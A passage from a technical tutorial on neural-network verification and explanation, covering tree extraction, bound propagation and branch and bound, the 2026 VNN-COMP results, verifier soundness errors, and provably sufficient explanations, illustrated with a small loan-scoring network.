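The main objection to extraction is that a property proved for the copy may not hold for the network. The four-leaf loan tree accepts everyone with x1 up to 0.1 and x2 up to 0.7, but the loan network refuses the applicant at (0.1, 0.7). The copy can also have a flaw that the network lacks. In simplified Pong, verification showed that the tree's paddle could swing back and forth and miss a ball that started near the edge of the screen. The network did not make this mistake, though Bastani and colleagues could not tell whether it made others.

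The usual reply is to use the network only to train the tree, and then deploy the tree. Nobody has to prove anything about the network if it makes no decisions. Bastani and colleagues added one question at the top of the Pong tree to avoid the bad move, and proved that the repaired tree never loses. This approach works when the tree performs well enough, as it did in Pong, but not on the tasks where a tree loses half the reward. The tree may also need different inputs. The Atari Pong network used the raw pictures, whereas the tree needs seven numbers, such as the ball's position and speed, and the proof doesn't cover the software that extracts them.

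Developers who keep the network need to measure how often its decisions differ from the tree's. If applicants are spread evenly over all possible values, the loan tree and the network give different decisions for 7.1% of them. If the lender cannot calculate this figure, it can bound it with the random-sampling guarantee described earlier.

A verifier can also compare the two models on each leaf of the tree. When x2 is below 0.375, the network's score stays below 0.25, so both models accept, and when x2 is at least 0.75, both refuse. Anything the lender proves about the tree's decisions for these applicants also holds for the network. The models disagree only on applications between those limits, which the lender could send to a loan officer.

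How often a copied policy disagrees with the original can be a very misleading measure of its performance. Bastani and colleagues constructed a T-step task in which one policy differs from the best policy only 1/T of the time but gets no reward, because its one mistake forfeits all of it. Another policy differs at almost every step and gets nearly the full reward. Developers should therefore compare total rewards as well, and count disagreements in the states the copy reaches when it chooses the actions.

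### When a tree is too large to read

Reducing the disagreement usually takes more leaves. Dividing the middle range of x2 into equal strips, each with its own limit on x1, gives these results for the loan tree:

| Strips | Leaves | Disagreement with the network |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 3.5% |
| 8 | 18 | 0.9% |
| 71 | 144 | 0.1% |

The largest of these trees uses many splits to test whether x1 + x2 is at least 0.75. A tree that could test the sum directly would need only two leaves.

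No fixed number of leaves separates readable trees from unreadable ones. Babbar and colleagues cite studies in which people found trees with fewer leaves easier to understand and, for the same number of leaves, preferred deep trees to shallow ones. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that large VIPER trees are not simulatable, because people can't do the calculations themselves. The perfect Atari Pong tree, for example, has 385 leaves. A tree with 64 leaves earns 20 out of 21 points, so most of the larger tree's leaves add only the last point.

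A model written as a program can still be hard to understand. In *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), one rule for assigning work to machines combines five measurements using weights such as 0.79 and −1.84. Neither that paper nor *DiPRL* (2026), which learns programs made of "if" statements, tested whether people understand the resulting programs.

When a tree is too large, developers can prune it and measure how much performance it loses. Ringer and Tokic remove the branches that a policy uses least and rerun the policy after each change. On a spacecraft-landing task, a tree with 1,024 leaves earned about 90% of the network's reward. The 116-leaf tree earned 52%, but the 32-leaf tree earned 78%. Results varied a lot between runs, but the pattern suggests testing several sizes instead of stopping at the first drop in reward.

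If developers have a full model of how actions change the state, they can prove a limit on how much performance is lost by simplifying a policy. *dtControl 2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot crossing a slippery hillside to reach a place that needs repair. An exact decision tree for the best policy had 33 nodes. Leaving out decisions that don't affect the result, such as those for places the robot never visits, reduced it to 21. Allowing the chance of success to fall by at most 0.001 reduced it to five, which amount to "go up to the edge, then right, then down".

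Some decisions have too many cases to fit in one small tree. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for shields, which are programs that block a policy's unsafe actions. It uses several small trees and shows the user only the ones that apply. In the paper's driving example, the first tree classifies the situation as critical because an obstacle is between 3 and 10 metres away. A second tree, built for critical situations, shows that below 5 metres the car may only brake. If the user asks why the car can't keep its speed, a third diagram shows the next few steps leading to the collision.

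## Running a verifier, and how large a network it can handle

When no small tree performs well enough to replace a network, developers have to verify the network itself. A verifier is *sound* if it never reports a false property as proved, and *complete* if it always proves or disproves the property, given enough time. Guy Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that verifying a ReLU network is NP-hard. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) points out that verifiers for large networks are therefore usually sound but incomplete.

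### Why exact verification is NP-hard

A ReLU network can encode any 3SAT problem. Suppose p, q and r are switches that are each 0 or 1, and one of the problem's conditions is "p or q or r". The unit ReLU(1 − p − q − r) outputs 1 if all three switches are 0, and 0 otherwise. For the condition "p or not q or r", we replace q with 1 − q, which gives ReLU(q − p − r). With one unit for each condition, the sum of the outputs is 0 exactly when the switches satisfy every condition.

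But a network's inputs can also lie between 0 and 1, and setting every switch to one half also makes this sum 0. To rule this out, the network uses two more units per switch to compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), and adds the results in a second sum. The expression equals x up to one half and 1 − x above that, so between 0 and 1 it is zero only at the two ends.

A verifier can now try to prove that no input makes both sums 0. Any counterexample is a solution to the 3SAT problem, and a proof shows that the problem has no solution. A verifier that always answered in polynomial time would therefore solve 3SAT, and with it every problem in NP, in polynomial time. This network has two layers, one of ReLU units and a final one of sums, and *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* (2022) likewise states that verification is NP-hard even for two-layer networks.

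NP-hardness describes the worst case. The verification competition VNN-COMP includes 100 networks built from random 3SAT problems in a similar way, with up to 100 switches each. Ladner and colleagues report that four verifiers settled all 100 in 2026.

### Interval and linear bounds

Most verifiers rely on bound propagation, which computes, layer by layer, limits that the network's values cannot exceed over a set of inputs. Suppose another of the lender's programs crashes on scores below −0.6, so the lender wants a proof that the loan network never outputs such a score, even for faulty records. P then allows any x1 and x2 from 0 to 1, and Q is y ≥ −0.6.

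The simplest method uses intervals. The first unit receives x1 + x2 − 0.5, which lies between −0.5 and 1.5, so it outputs between 0 and 1.5. The second receives x1 − x2, which lies between −1 and 1, so it outputs between 0 and 1. The score is the first output minus the second, so it lies between −1 and 1.5. These limits are correct, but they don't prove that y ≥ −0.6. A score of −1 would require the first unit to output 0 and the second to output 1, but the second outputs 1 only at (1, 0), where the first outputs 0.5.

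Zonotopes keep track of such links. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes a zonotope as the set of points reached from a centre by moving along several fixed directions, each by any amount from −1 to 1. For the loan network, x1 = 0.5 + 0.5a and x2 = 0.5 + 0.5b, where a and b range from −1 to 1. The first unit receives 0.5 + 0.5a + 0.5b and the second receives 0.5a − 0.5b, so the two inputs remain linked through a and b.

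Zonotopes pass through weighted sums exactly, as *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) explains. They lose precision at a ReLU unit that may be on or off. The verifier encloses the unit's bent graph in a strip between two parallel lines and adds a new symbol for the position within the strip. For the loan network, this raises the lower limit from −1 to −0.875. Since every such unit adds a symbol, *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* advises limiting the number of symbols to keep the calculation fast.

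Linear bounds give the verifier more choice. It needs one straight line above each undecided unit's graph and one below, and the two don't have to be parallel. The best line above the second unit is (x1 − x2 + 1)/2. Below the first unit, any line with a slope s between 0 and 1 is valid, so

y ≥ s × (x1 + x2 − 0.5) − (x1 − x2 + 1)/2

With a slope s of 0 or 1, the lowest value of the right-hand side is −1, which is no better than the interval bound. With s = 0.5, the right-hand side simplifies to x2 − 0.75, so the score is at least −0.75. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, searches for good slopes by gradient ascent, and the α in its name refers to these slopes.

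### Branch and bound

No choice of slope proves that y ≥ −0.6, so the verifier has to divide the problem into cases. Branch and bound works like this:

1. Search for a counterexample, for instance by following the gradient towards lower scores.
2. If there is none in sight, compute a bound. Stop if it proves the property.
3. Otherwise choose a unit that may be on or off, and treat the two cases separately.
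4. Discard the cases that the new bounds prove, and split the others again.

The loan network needs three cases:

| First unit | Second unit | Score | Lowest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | on or off | −ReLU(x1 − x2) | −0.5 |
| on | off | x1 + x2 − 0.5 | 0 |
| on | on | 2 × x2 − 0.5 | −0.5 |

When x1 + x2 is at most 0.5, the first unit is off and neither input can exceed 0.5, so the second unit outputs at most 0.5. When the first unit is on, the best linear bound is still −0.75, so the verifier has to split on the second unit as well. The true minimum over the whole square is −0.5, reached for example at (0.5, 0), so y ≥ −0.6 holds.

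A verifier also needs a cheap way to use the condition that defines a case. When the first unit is off and the second is on, the score is x2 − x1. Over the whole square this can be as low as −1, at (1, 0), but that point belongs to a different case. Here x1 + x2 − 0.5 is at most zero, so adding a positive multiple of it can only lower the result:

x2 − x1 ≥ (x2 − x1) + β × (x1 + x2 − 0.5)

With β = 1, the right-hand side is 2 × x2 − 0.5, which is never below −0.5. The β in α,β-CROWN refers to multipliers like this one.

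Once the verifier has fixed every unit as on or off, the network is a linear formula whose lowest value the verifier can find exactly. Branch and bound is therefore complete for ReLU networks, but n undecided units can produce 2ⁿ cases. The aircraft networks in the ACAS Xu benchmark have 300 units each, which would mean about 10⁹⁰ cases. Early attempts to verify their specifications took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 three tools settled all 186 instances, with a limit of about two minutes each.

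This is possible because many units are always on or always off over the given region, and because good bounds let the verifier settle many cases at once. ReluSplitter, a program for making harder benchmarks, removes the first advantage without changing what a network computes. Suppose a unit's input z always lies between 1 and 2, so the unit is always on and outputs z. The expression 1.5 + ReLU(z − 1.5) − ReLU(1.5 − z) also equals z, but each of its two units can be on or off.

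SuperSimple, an intentionally basic entry in the 2026 competition, searches for counterexamples and computes linear bounds but never splits. It found 1,007 violations and only 544 proofs, while α,β-CROWN found 1,182 violations and 1,982 proofs. Splitting therefore seems to matter much more for proofs than for counterexamples. The comparison exaggerates the effect somewhat, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor (GPU) and some benchmarks leave out instances that simple linear bounds can prove.

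### The 2026 competition

The organisers of VNN-COMP run every tool on rented machines of equal cost, with settings chosen by the tool's developers. A tool gets 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample, gets none for a timeout and loses 150 for a wrong answer. On each benchmark, the best tool's total is scaled to 100 and the others in proportion, so a benchmark with 12 instances about control systems counts as much as one with 1,080 about a chatbot filter.

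Eleven teams entered 13 tools in 2026. A year earlier eight teams had submitted tools and one had withdrawn, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The regular track in 2026 had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances. These are the results of the five leading tools and SuperSimple:

| Tool | Score out of 2,400 | Proved | Violated | Incorrect |
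|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 instances, or 94%, and Vibecheck 3,108, or 92%. In the smaller extended track, α,β-CROWN settled all 245 instances and Vibecheck 232. Vibecheck was new, and its developers at Stony Brook University produced it in two months with the coding tool Claude Code. Like α,β-CROWN, it combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a GPU.

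The totals depend partly on the chatbot filter, a network with about 4,000 parameters that supplies almost a third of the regular instances. Both leaders settled all of those instances, and without them α,β-CROWN's share falls to 91%. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks, one of them with researchers at Northeastern University, so the selection may suit its methods.

Some of the incorrect results are reported violations without a valid counterexample rather than false proofs. Agate, an unfinished tool, had the most incorrect results, with 955. Its developer traced many of its problems to a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, of which 86 were on the chatbot filter.

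### Five measures of size

People often describe a verifier's reach by the number of parameters in the largest network it has handled. The difficulty also depends on how many inputs can vary, how large the input region is, which operations the network uses and how many properties people want to prove. The benchmarks differ in all of these:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Varying inputs | Settled by α,β-CROWN | Settled by Vibecheck |
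|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone stability | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 | 111 of 200 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 36 of 45 | 22 of 45 |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 | 158 of 200 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 | 32 of 32 |
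| VGGNet-16 | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 of 18 | 16 of 18 |

**Parameters** mainly determine how much time and memory it takes to compute one bound. Standard programs for linear bounds keep the weights and the coefficients of the lines on a single GPU, which limits the size of network they can process. Expressing lower bounds for 1,000 units in terms of 150,528 inputs takes about 150 million coefficients, and the upper bounds take as many again. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) adapts two methods from the training of large models to spread this data over several GPUs. But more memory doesn't reduce the number of cases to split. Even on the drone benchmark, with 275 parameters, only the two leading tools settled more than 9 of the 80 instances.

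The number of **inputs** matters because a verifier can split input ranges instead of ReLU units. Halving all five input ranges of an ACAS Xu network produces 32 boxes, but halving 3,072 ranges produces 2³⁰⁷². PyRAT therefore splits inputs on small problems and ReLU units on larger networks. A violation can still be easy to find when there are many inputs. In one aerospace benchmark with about 1.2 million inputs, four tools found counterexamples for all six specifications.

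**The size of the region** affects how many units are undecided. If the lender's specification covered only values of x1 and x2 up to 0.5, intervals alone would prove that y ≥ −0.6, because the second unit could output at most 0.5. One benchmark on recognising objects in a room allows the camera to move by a hundredth of a millimetre or turn by 0.00025 degrees, though a robot's camera moves much further than that. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of the benchmark's 100 instances, on networks with up to 7.4 million parameters.

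**Operations** differ in how closely straight lines can approximate them. The traffic-sign networks use the sign function, which jumps from −1 to 1 at zero, so a tiny change in a unit's input can reverse its output. The tools found violations in this benchmark but didn't prove any instance.

**The number of properties** multiplies the work. To prove that a network with 200 classes keeps its answer for one picture, a verifier has to compare the right class with 199 others. Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed one of the 2026 benchmarks, ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness properties, 10,000 for each of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property. It ran out of time on 2,994 properties, which would take about 35 days if it worked on one at a time.

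### Transformers

These measures explain why VGGNet-16, an image network with 138 million parameters, appears beside vision transformers of two or three layers. VGGNet-16 consists of convolutions, ReLU units and max pooling, which keeps the largest of several values. Convolutions are weighted sums, so bounds pass through them exactly. Some of the network's specifications change a single pixel, which leaves most units' inputs almost unchanged. The time limits also average 20 minutes per instance.

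Transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, use an operation called attention. Attention computes a score for each part of the input, converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1 (the softmax function), and takes a weighted average. Suppose there are two scores, each between −1 and 1. Each weight then lies between about 0.12 and 0.88. If both values being averaged are 1, the average is always 1, but a verifier that bounds the weights separately would put it between 0.24 and 1.76. Such errors can grow as they pass through further layers.

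The vision benchmark therefore uses networks with few layers and few attention heads (parallel copies of the attention operation). It also replaces layer normalisation, which rescales values by an amount that depends on the input, with batch normalisation, which uses fixed amounts once training is over. These networks classify only about 60% of unaltered pictures correctly. α,β-CROWN settled 61.5% of the instances within the 100-second limit. The benchmark leaves out cases that simple linear bounds could prove, so this figure understates what α,β-CROWN can do on these networks.

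Better shapes for enclosing the values could help. Winninger, Urban and Wei (2025), in *Scaling Hybrid Constrained Zonotopes with Optimisation*, explain that ordinary zonotopes cannot represent softmax precisely. Hybrid constrained zonotopes are more expressive because they add linear constraints and binary variables, but computing bounds from them has required a solver whose running time grows exponentially. Their method uses optimisation to avoid needing such a solver.

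In September 2026 Thanh Le and two developers of NeuralSAT, Hai Duong and ThanhVu Nguyen, proposed ZonoGPT, which Ladner and colleagues list with the subtitle "Towards an abstract domain for verifying large GPT models". An abstract domain is a family of shapes, such as boxes or zonotopes, that a verifier uses to enclose a network's possible values. ZonoGPT thus aims to provide a family suited to the architecture of large language models. The competition has only tested transformers shrunk for the purpose, and none of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe is a GPT model, so the competition's results don't show how large a model ZonoGPT can handle.

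Researchers also test new shapes on transformers much smaller than the competition's. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), for example, uses zonotopes extended with polynomials and extra conditions. Its synthetic experiments use a two-layer transformer with 1,218 parameters, trained to 100% accuracy on a two-class task, and add a four-layer transformer to study scaling.

### Errors in the verifier

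A verifier is a program and can have bugs. The competition penalises a false proof only if somebody produces a valid counterexample, so a false proof can go unnoticed. On the vision transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, while no other tool reported more than 123. ACT's proofs may be genuine, but the benchmark's designers had filtered out most instances with counterexamples and warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound tools. ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks.

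Some tools also report "proved" without a guarantee that the property holds. SobolBox samples the inputs and searches for extreme outputs, and its developer describes its proofs as "high-confidence but unsound". For large networks, NNV can fall back on conformal prediction, which gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

SoundnessBench tests for false proofs by planting counterexamples that standard searches rarely find. NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers on the benchmark's 60 instances. α,β-CROWN gave one, its only mistake in the regular track.

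Rounding is a subtler source of error. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 is slightly more than 0.6, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) is 0.6. Two programs that run the same network can therefore give different answers about whether an output exceeds a limit. Earlier competitions tolerated small violations of the specification, so a proof and a counterexample for the same instance could both count as correct.

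Since 2026, a counterexample's input must satisfy the specification exactly. If its output misses the required limit by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the counterexample can't be used to mark another tool's proof as wrong. A tool can also allow for rounding in its own bounds. PyRAT does this on CPUs, but its developers don't guarantee it on GPUs.

#### Checkable proofs

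Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network. Checking a proof usually means trusting the verifier, unless it also writes out a certificate that a simpler program can check. For the loan network, the certificate could list the cases and, for each one, a formula showing why the score can't fall below −0.5. When the first unit is off and the second is on, the formula is

y + 0.5 = (0.5 − x1 − x2) + 2 × x2

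Neither term on the right can be negative in this case. The checker only has to confirm that the two sides are equal, that both terms are at least zero, and that the listed cases cover the whole square. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier chose its slopes or multipliers. However, a proof with a million cases needs a certificate that covers all of them. Several research groups have worked on producing certificates, and the organisers of VNN-COMP want to require them eventually, but didn't in 2026.

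#### A certifier with a proof of its own

The alternative is to verify the verifier's code. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) does this for a simpler method based on Lipschitz bounds, which limit how fast an output can change as the input moves. The method finds the largest factor by which each layer can stretch the distance between two inputs, then multiplies these factors. ReLU never stretches distances, so the bound depends only on the weights.

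Ignoring the constant, the first layer of the loan network turns (x1, x2) into x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, which stretches every distance by a factor of √2. The final subtraction multiplies distances by at most another √2, so moving an applicant by a distance d changes the score by at most 2d. The applicant at (0.4, 0.9) has a score of 0.8, which is 0.55 above the refusal threshold, so no change smaller than 0.275 can reverse the decision. The true distance to the boundary is about 0.39, so the guarantee is sound but not as strong as it could be.

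Tobler and colleagues found three faults in an earlier certifier of this type, by Klas Leino and colleagues. To exploit the first, they trained an ordinary network on handwritten digits, then repeatedly halved the weights in one layer and doubled those in the next. This leaves the product of the stretching factors unchanged, but the certifier computed values that were much too small. It reported that the network classified 98.42% of 10,000 test digits correctly and robustly for changes of up to 1.58. The researchers found changes within that limit that altered the network's answer for 8,682 of the certified digits. Someone could use this fault to publish a fragile network that passes the check.

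The second fault was that the certifier approved any output whose values were all equal, even though the smallest change could break the tie. The third was that rounding turned some Lipschitz bounds into zero when weights were tiny. The earlier certifier also estimated its bounds with a method that doesn't guarantee they are high enough.

The new certifier computes the bounds once, with a sound method, and reuses them for every output. It represents numbers as exact fractions. Tobler and colleagues wrote it in Dafny, a language whose verifier checks code against a formal specification, in this case a definition of robustness. They chose a simple method partly because verifying a program takes about ten times as much effort as writing it. Their certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks. Its proof also treats the network's own arithmetic as exact, so some floating-point problems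 remain, as they acknowledge.

### Reading the answer

If the verifier reports a violation, developers should run the counterexample through the software they actually use and confirm that its input satisfies P. If the input could never occur, like (0.5, 0) for the loan network, they should correct P before changing the network. One counterexample doesn't show how common violations are.

If the verifier reports that the property holds, developers need to know whether this is a proof or a statistical estimate. For an important property, they can try a second tool. They should also check that at least one input satisfies P. If a typing error requires x1 to be both below 0.5 and above 0.6, no counterexample can exist, so the verifier will report that every property holds. Developers can usually catch such mistakes by running one permitted input and testing a property they know is false.

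If a verifier times out, it has neither proved nor disproved the property, but the bounds it has computed are still valid. If the verifier had stopped before splitting the loan network, the lender would still know that the score never falls below −0.75, which is enough to rule out a crash in a program that crashes only on scores below −0.8. Since the score at (0.5, 0) is −0.5, the lender would also know that the true minimum is between −0.75 and −0.5. After a timeout, developers can allow more time, divide the region into smaller parts, or retrain the network to make it easier to verify.

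Timeouts also affect comparisons between networks. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly and that a verifier proves will keep their class under every allowed change. Kaulen's results include two networks for the same small colour photographs, where each colour value may change by up to 2/255:

| Network | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Certified accuracy if every timeout were robust |
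|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| Wider | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |

The standard network has the higher certified accuracy, but the wider one could still be the more robust of the two.

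## Explanations that come with a proof

A verifier can also help explain a single decision by proving that some of the applicant's details were enough to determine it. Most popular explanation methods offer no such proof. They give each feature a number, called an attribution, meant to show how much the feature contributed to the output.

### An attribution of zero

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), a widely used attribution method, borrows a formula from game theory. It switches the features one at a time from a baseline to their actual values, and averages the change in output at each feature's turn over every possible order. For the applicant at (0.4, 0.9), with (0, 0) as the baseline, the loan network gives these changes:

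| Order | Change at x1's turn | Change at x2's turn |
|---|---|---|
| x1, then x2 | −0.4 | 1.2 |
| x2, then x1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0 | 0.8 |

Missing 40% of payments is enough for a refusal whatever else the applicant did, but a loan officer who saw the zero would probably conclude that missed payments played no part. The zero appears because one of the orders passes through (0.4, 0), which no applicant can produce.

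### Freeing one feature at a time

A sufficient reason makes a claim that a verifier can check. The basic algorithm for finding one is short:

1. Fix every feature at its actual value.
2. Free one feature, so that it can take any allowed value, and ask the verifier whether the decision can change.
3. If the verifier proves that it can't, leave the feature free. If the verifier finds a counterexample, fix the feature again and keep it in the explanation.
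4. Go on to the next feature until each has had one turn.

Each feature needs to be tested only once. A feature that had to stay fixed will still have to after more features are freed, because freeing features only gives the decision more ways to change. Dropping any feature from the final set would therefore allow the decision to change, although testing the features in a different order might have led to a smaller set.

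For the applicant at (0.4, 0.9), suppose first that x1 and x2 can each be anything from 0 to 1. With x2 fixed at 0.9, the score is at least 0.4 for every x1, so x1 can be freed. Freeing x2 as well would allow (0, 0), which the network accepts, so the explanation is x2 = 0.9. Trying to free x2 first gives the same explanation, because the network accepts (0.4, 0), with a score of −0.4.

If the verifier is also given the constraint x1 ≤ x2, fixing x1 at 0.4 keeps the score at 0.3 or more. An algorithm that frees x2 first therefore returns the explanation x1 = 0.4, while one that frees x1 first still returns x2 = 0.9. Both explanations are correct, but the applicant may need the one about x1. An applicant told only about x2 might stop paying late but still miss 40% of payments, and be refused again at (0.4, 0.4).

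### How background knowledge changes explanations

Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, studied how background knowledge affects two kinds of explanation. A sufficient reason explains why the model made a particular decision. A contrastive explanation shows why it didn't make a different one, by giving a minimal set of features that could reverse the decision if they changed and the rest stayed the same.

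Knowledge rules out some inputs, which leaves fewer counterexamples to a proposed sufficient reason. The applicant at (0.4, 0.6) has a score of 0.5. Without the knowledge that x1 ≤ x2, both values are needed to guarantee the refusal, since (0, 0.6) scores 0.1 and (0.4, 0) scores −0.4. That knowledge rules out (0.4, 0), and x1 = 0.4 is then enough on its own.

Ruling out inputs also leaves fewer ways to reverse a decision, so contrastive explanations tend to get longer. Without the knowledge, changing x2 alone to 0 reverses the decision for the applicant at (0.4, 0.9), but with it both features have to change. The longer explanation is better here because the change in the shorter one is impossible.

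Yu and colleagues proved that both effects hold in general: any minimal sufficient reason contains one that is minimal given the knowledge, and any contrastive explanation that respects the knowledge contains one that ignores it. They then measured the effects on 62 versions of 24 datasets. These are the average sizes of the smallest explanations for binarized neural networks, a simplified type that used up to 122 hidden units here:

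| Data | "Why" explanation, without → with knowledge | "Why not" explanation, without → with knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 7.51 → 3.00 | 1.40 → 2.15 |
| COMPAS | 4.40 → 2.79 | 1.19 → 1.30 |
| Loans | 4.36 → 2.49 | 1.35 → 1.90 |

For these networks, using the knowledge reduced the average time for a "why" explanation from 196 to 152 milliseconds but increased it for a "why not" explanation from 179 to 199 milliseconds.

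A program, rather than an expert, supplied the knowledge in these experiments by extracting rules that held for every training example, such as "a husband is married". On held-out data the rules were over 99% accurate on average, but with nearly 2,000 rules per dataset, some are probably false for some people. An explanation that depends on a false rule is no longer guaranteed. Yu and colleagues therefore added a procedure that lists the rules an explanation depends on, so a person can check them.

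Yu and colleagues also tested explanations from three popular methods, SHAP, LIME and Anchor. LIME fits a weighted sum to a model's outputs near one input, and Anchor searches for features that almost always determine the decision. For the binarized networks, only 59% of SHAP's explanations, 8% of LIME's and 7% of Anchor's were correct by the formal definitions. When they excluded counterexamples that broke the extracted rules, these figures rose to 95%, 48% and 70%. The test mainly shows that people shouldn't read SHAP's and LIME's outputs as sufficient reasons, which neither method was designed to produce.

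### Explaining decisions about pictures

*VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) applies the one-at-a-time algorithm to image networks, letting each free pixel change only by a limited amount. It measures how much the network's confidence changes when it alters each pixel alone, and frees the least influential pixels first.

One test used handwritten digits of 784 pixels, a network with two hidden layers of ten units, and allowed changes of up to 5%. Explanations averaged 181 pixels and took an average of 175 seconds to compute. Freeing the pixels in random order produced explanations averaging 294 pixels. On traffic signs of 1,024 pixels, with a small convolutional network and changes of up to 0.5%, explanations averaged 357 pixels and took 14 minutes.

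Many pixels in the digit explanations were in the black background, because white pixels there could turn the digit into another one. Every pixel in an explanation comes with a counterexample, so a reader can see an image that the network would have classified differently.

Wu and colleagues compared VeriX's explanations with those from Anchors, which took 13 seconds and averaged 495 pixels on the digits. They replaced the pixels outside each explanation with parts of other pictures, up to 1,000 times. Only 37 of the 100 explanations from Anchors preserved the network's answer every time. But this test changes pixels by much more than 5%, so VeriX's proofs don't guarantee that its own explanations would pass.

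The algorithm still works with an incomplete verifier. If the verifier can't resolve a query, the pixel stays in the explanation, which may then be larger than necessary but is sufficient. On the small digit network, using an incomplete verifier raised the average explanation size from 181 to 331 pixels. It also allowed the algorithm to handle larger networks, though each picture took 2.4 hours on a traffic-sign network with about 106,000 ReLU units.

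*Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) presents a successor, VeriX+, which produces smaller explanations in less time. It frees pixels in groups, so that one proof can cover many pixels, and divides a group when the proof fails. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) presents FaVeX, which switches between freeing groups and freeing single pixels. FaVeX can reuse the verifier's case splits from the previous query. It also starts each search for a counterexample from the most promising input found so far and changes only the newly freed pixels.

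They ran all three search strategies with the same verifier. These are the average results on handwritten digits:

| ReLU units | Allowed change | One at a time | In groups | FaVeX | Pixels in FaVeX's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 183 s | 65 s | 21 s | 71 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 243 s | 146 s | 48 s | 83 |
| 24,600 | 0.25 | 1,165 s | 1,027 s | 613 s | 255 |
| 230,000 | 0.25 | 7,980 s | 9,165 s | 4,447 s | 457 |

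The last row covers only three pictures. On these, the verifier was slower with groups of pixels than with single pixels, because most groups contained a pixel that had to stay fixed and had to be divided repeatedly. Reusing cases helped on small networks but not on the two largest.

For those two networks, all three strategies used a new way of handling timeouts. Under the original rule, an undecided pixel goes back to its actual value. On the largest network, this took about four hours per picture and produced no counterexamples. De Palma and colleagues instead let undecided pixels keep changing while they test the others, which makes counterexamples easier to find. The final explanation separates the 207 of its 457 pixels that came with a counterexample from the other 250 or so, which were undecided.

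### Exact SHAP values

SHAP values are usually estimates, because the exact calculation needs a feature's effect for every combination of the other features. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) uses a verifier's bounds to avoid listing every combination. It bounds the effect over a whole group of combinations, multiplies the bounds by the group's weight in the SHAP formula, and adds up the groups. It then splits groups until the bounds are close enough together.

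In the loan example, x1 changes the score by −0.4 when x2 is at its baseline and by 0.4 when x2 has its actual value. Bounds that cover both cases put the SHAP value of x1 between −0.4 and 0.4. Splitting on x2 gives two groups with known effects and equal weights, so the exact value is the average of the two effects, which is 0.

On tabular data, listing every combination of features was faster than Verified SHAP for up to about 20 features, but ran out of memory beyond that. Verified SHAP computed exact values for 25 features in 316 seconds. For 60 features, it took 13 seconds to bound each value to within 10% of the network's output. It could not find tight bounds on three other datasets, although they had fewer than 60 features.

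The number of combinations is a poor guide to the running time. In one test, Boetius and colleagues divided a picture of a digit into 64 squares, which gives more than 10¹⁹ combinations. Computing the exact values for a convolutional network took only 34 seconds, because the verifier found that the output was constant over large groups of combinations. The type of network also affects the running time. On a mushroom dataset, replacing ReLU with the smooth function tanh raised it from 25 to 670 seconds.

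Researchers can test estimates against exact values. But exact values don't help the loan officer, because the misleading zero for x1 was already exact.

### Why additive structure makes proofs cheaper

A neural additive model is an additive model in which each feature's curve is a small network with one input. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) shows how to find a smallest sufficient reason for such a model efficiently.

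Suppose a refused applicant's score is 1.0 above the threshold, and four features could lower it by at most 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9. In an additive model, these reductions add up. Freeing the first three features lowers the score by at most 0.9, so the fourth feature alone is a sufficient reason for the refusal. If the one-at-a-time algorithm freed the fourth feature first, only 0.1 of the margin would remain, and it would have to keep the other three.

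The method must therefore sort the features by their largest possible reduction. A verifier bounds each reduction separately, on a network with a single input, and stops as soon as the bounds are precise enough to determine the order. A binary search then finds how many features can be free at once, which takes about ten queries for 1,000 features. In a general network, one feature's effect depends on the others, so no such order exists and the number of queries can grow exponentially.

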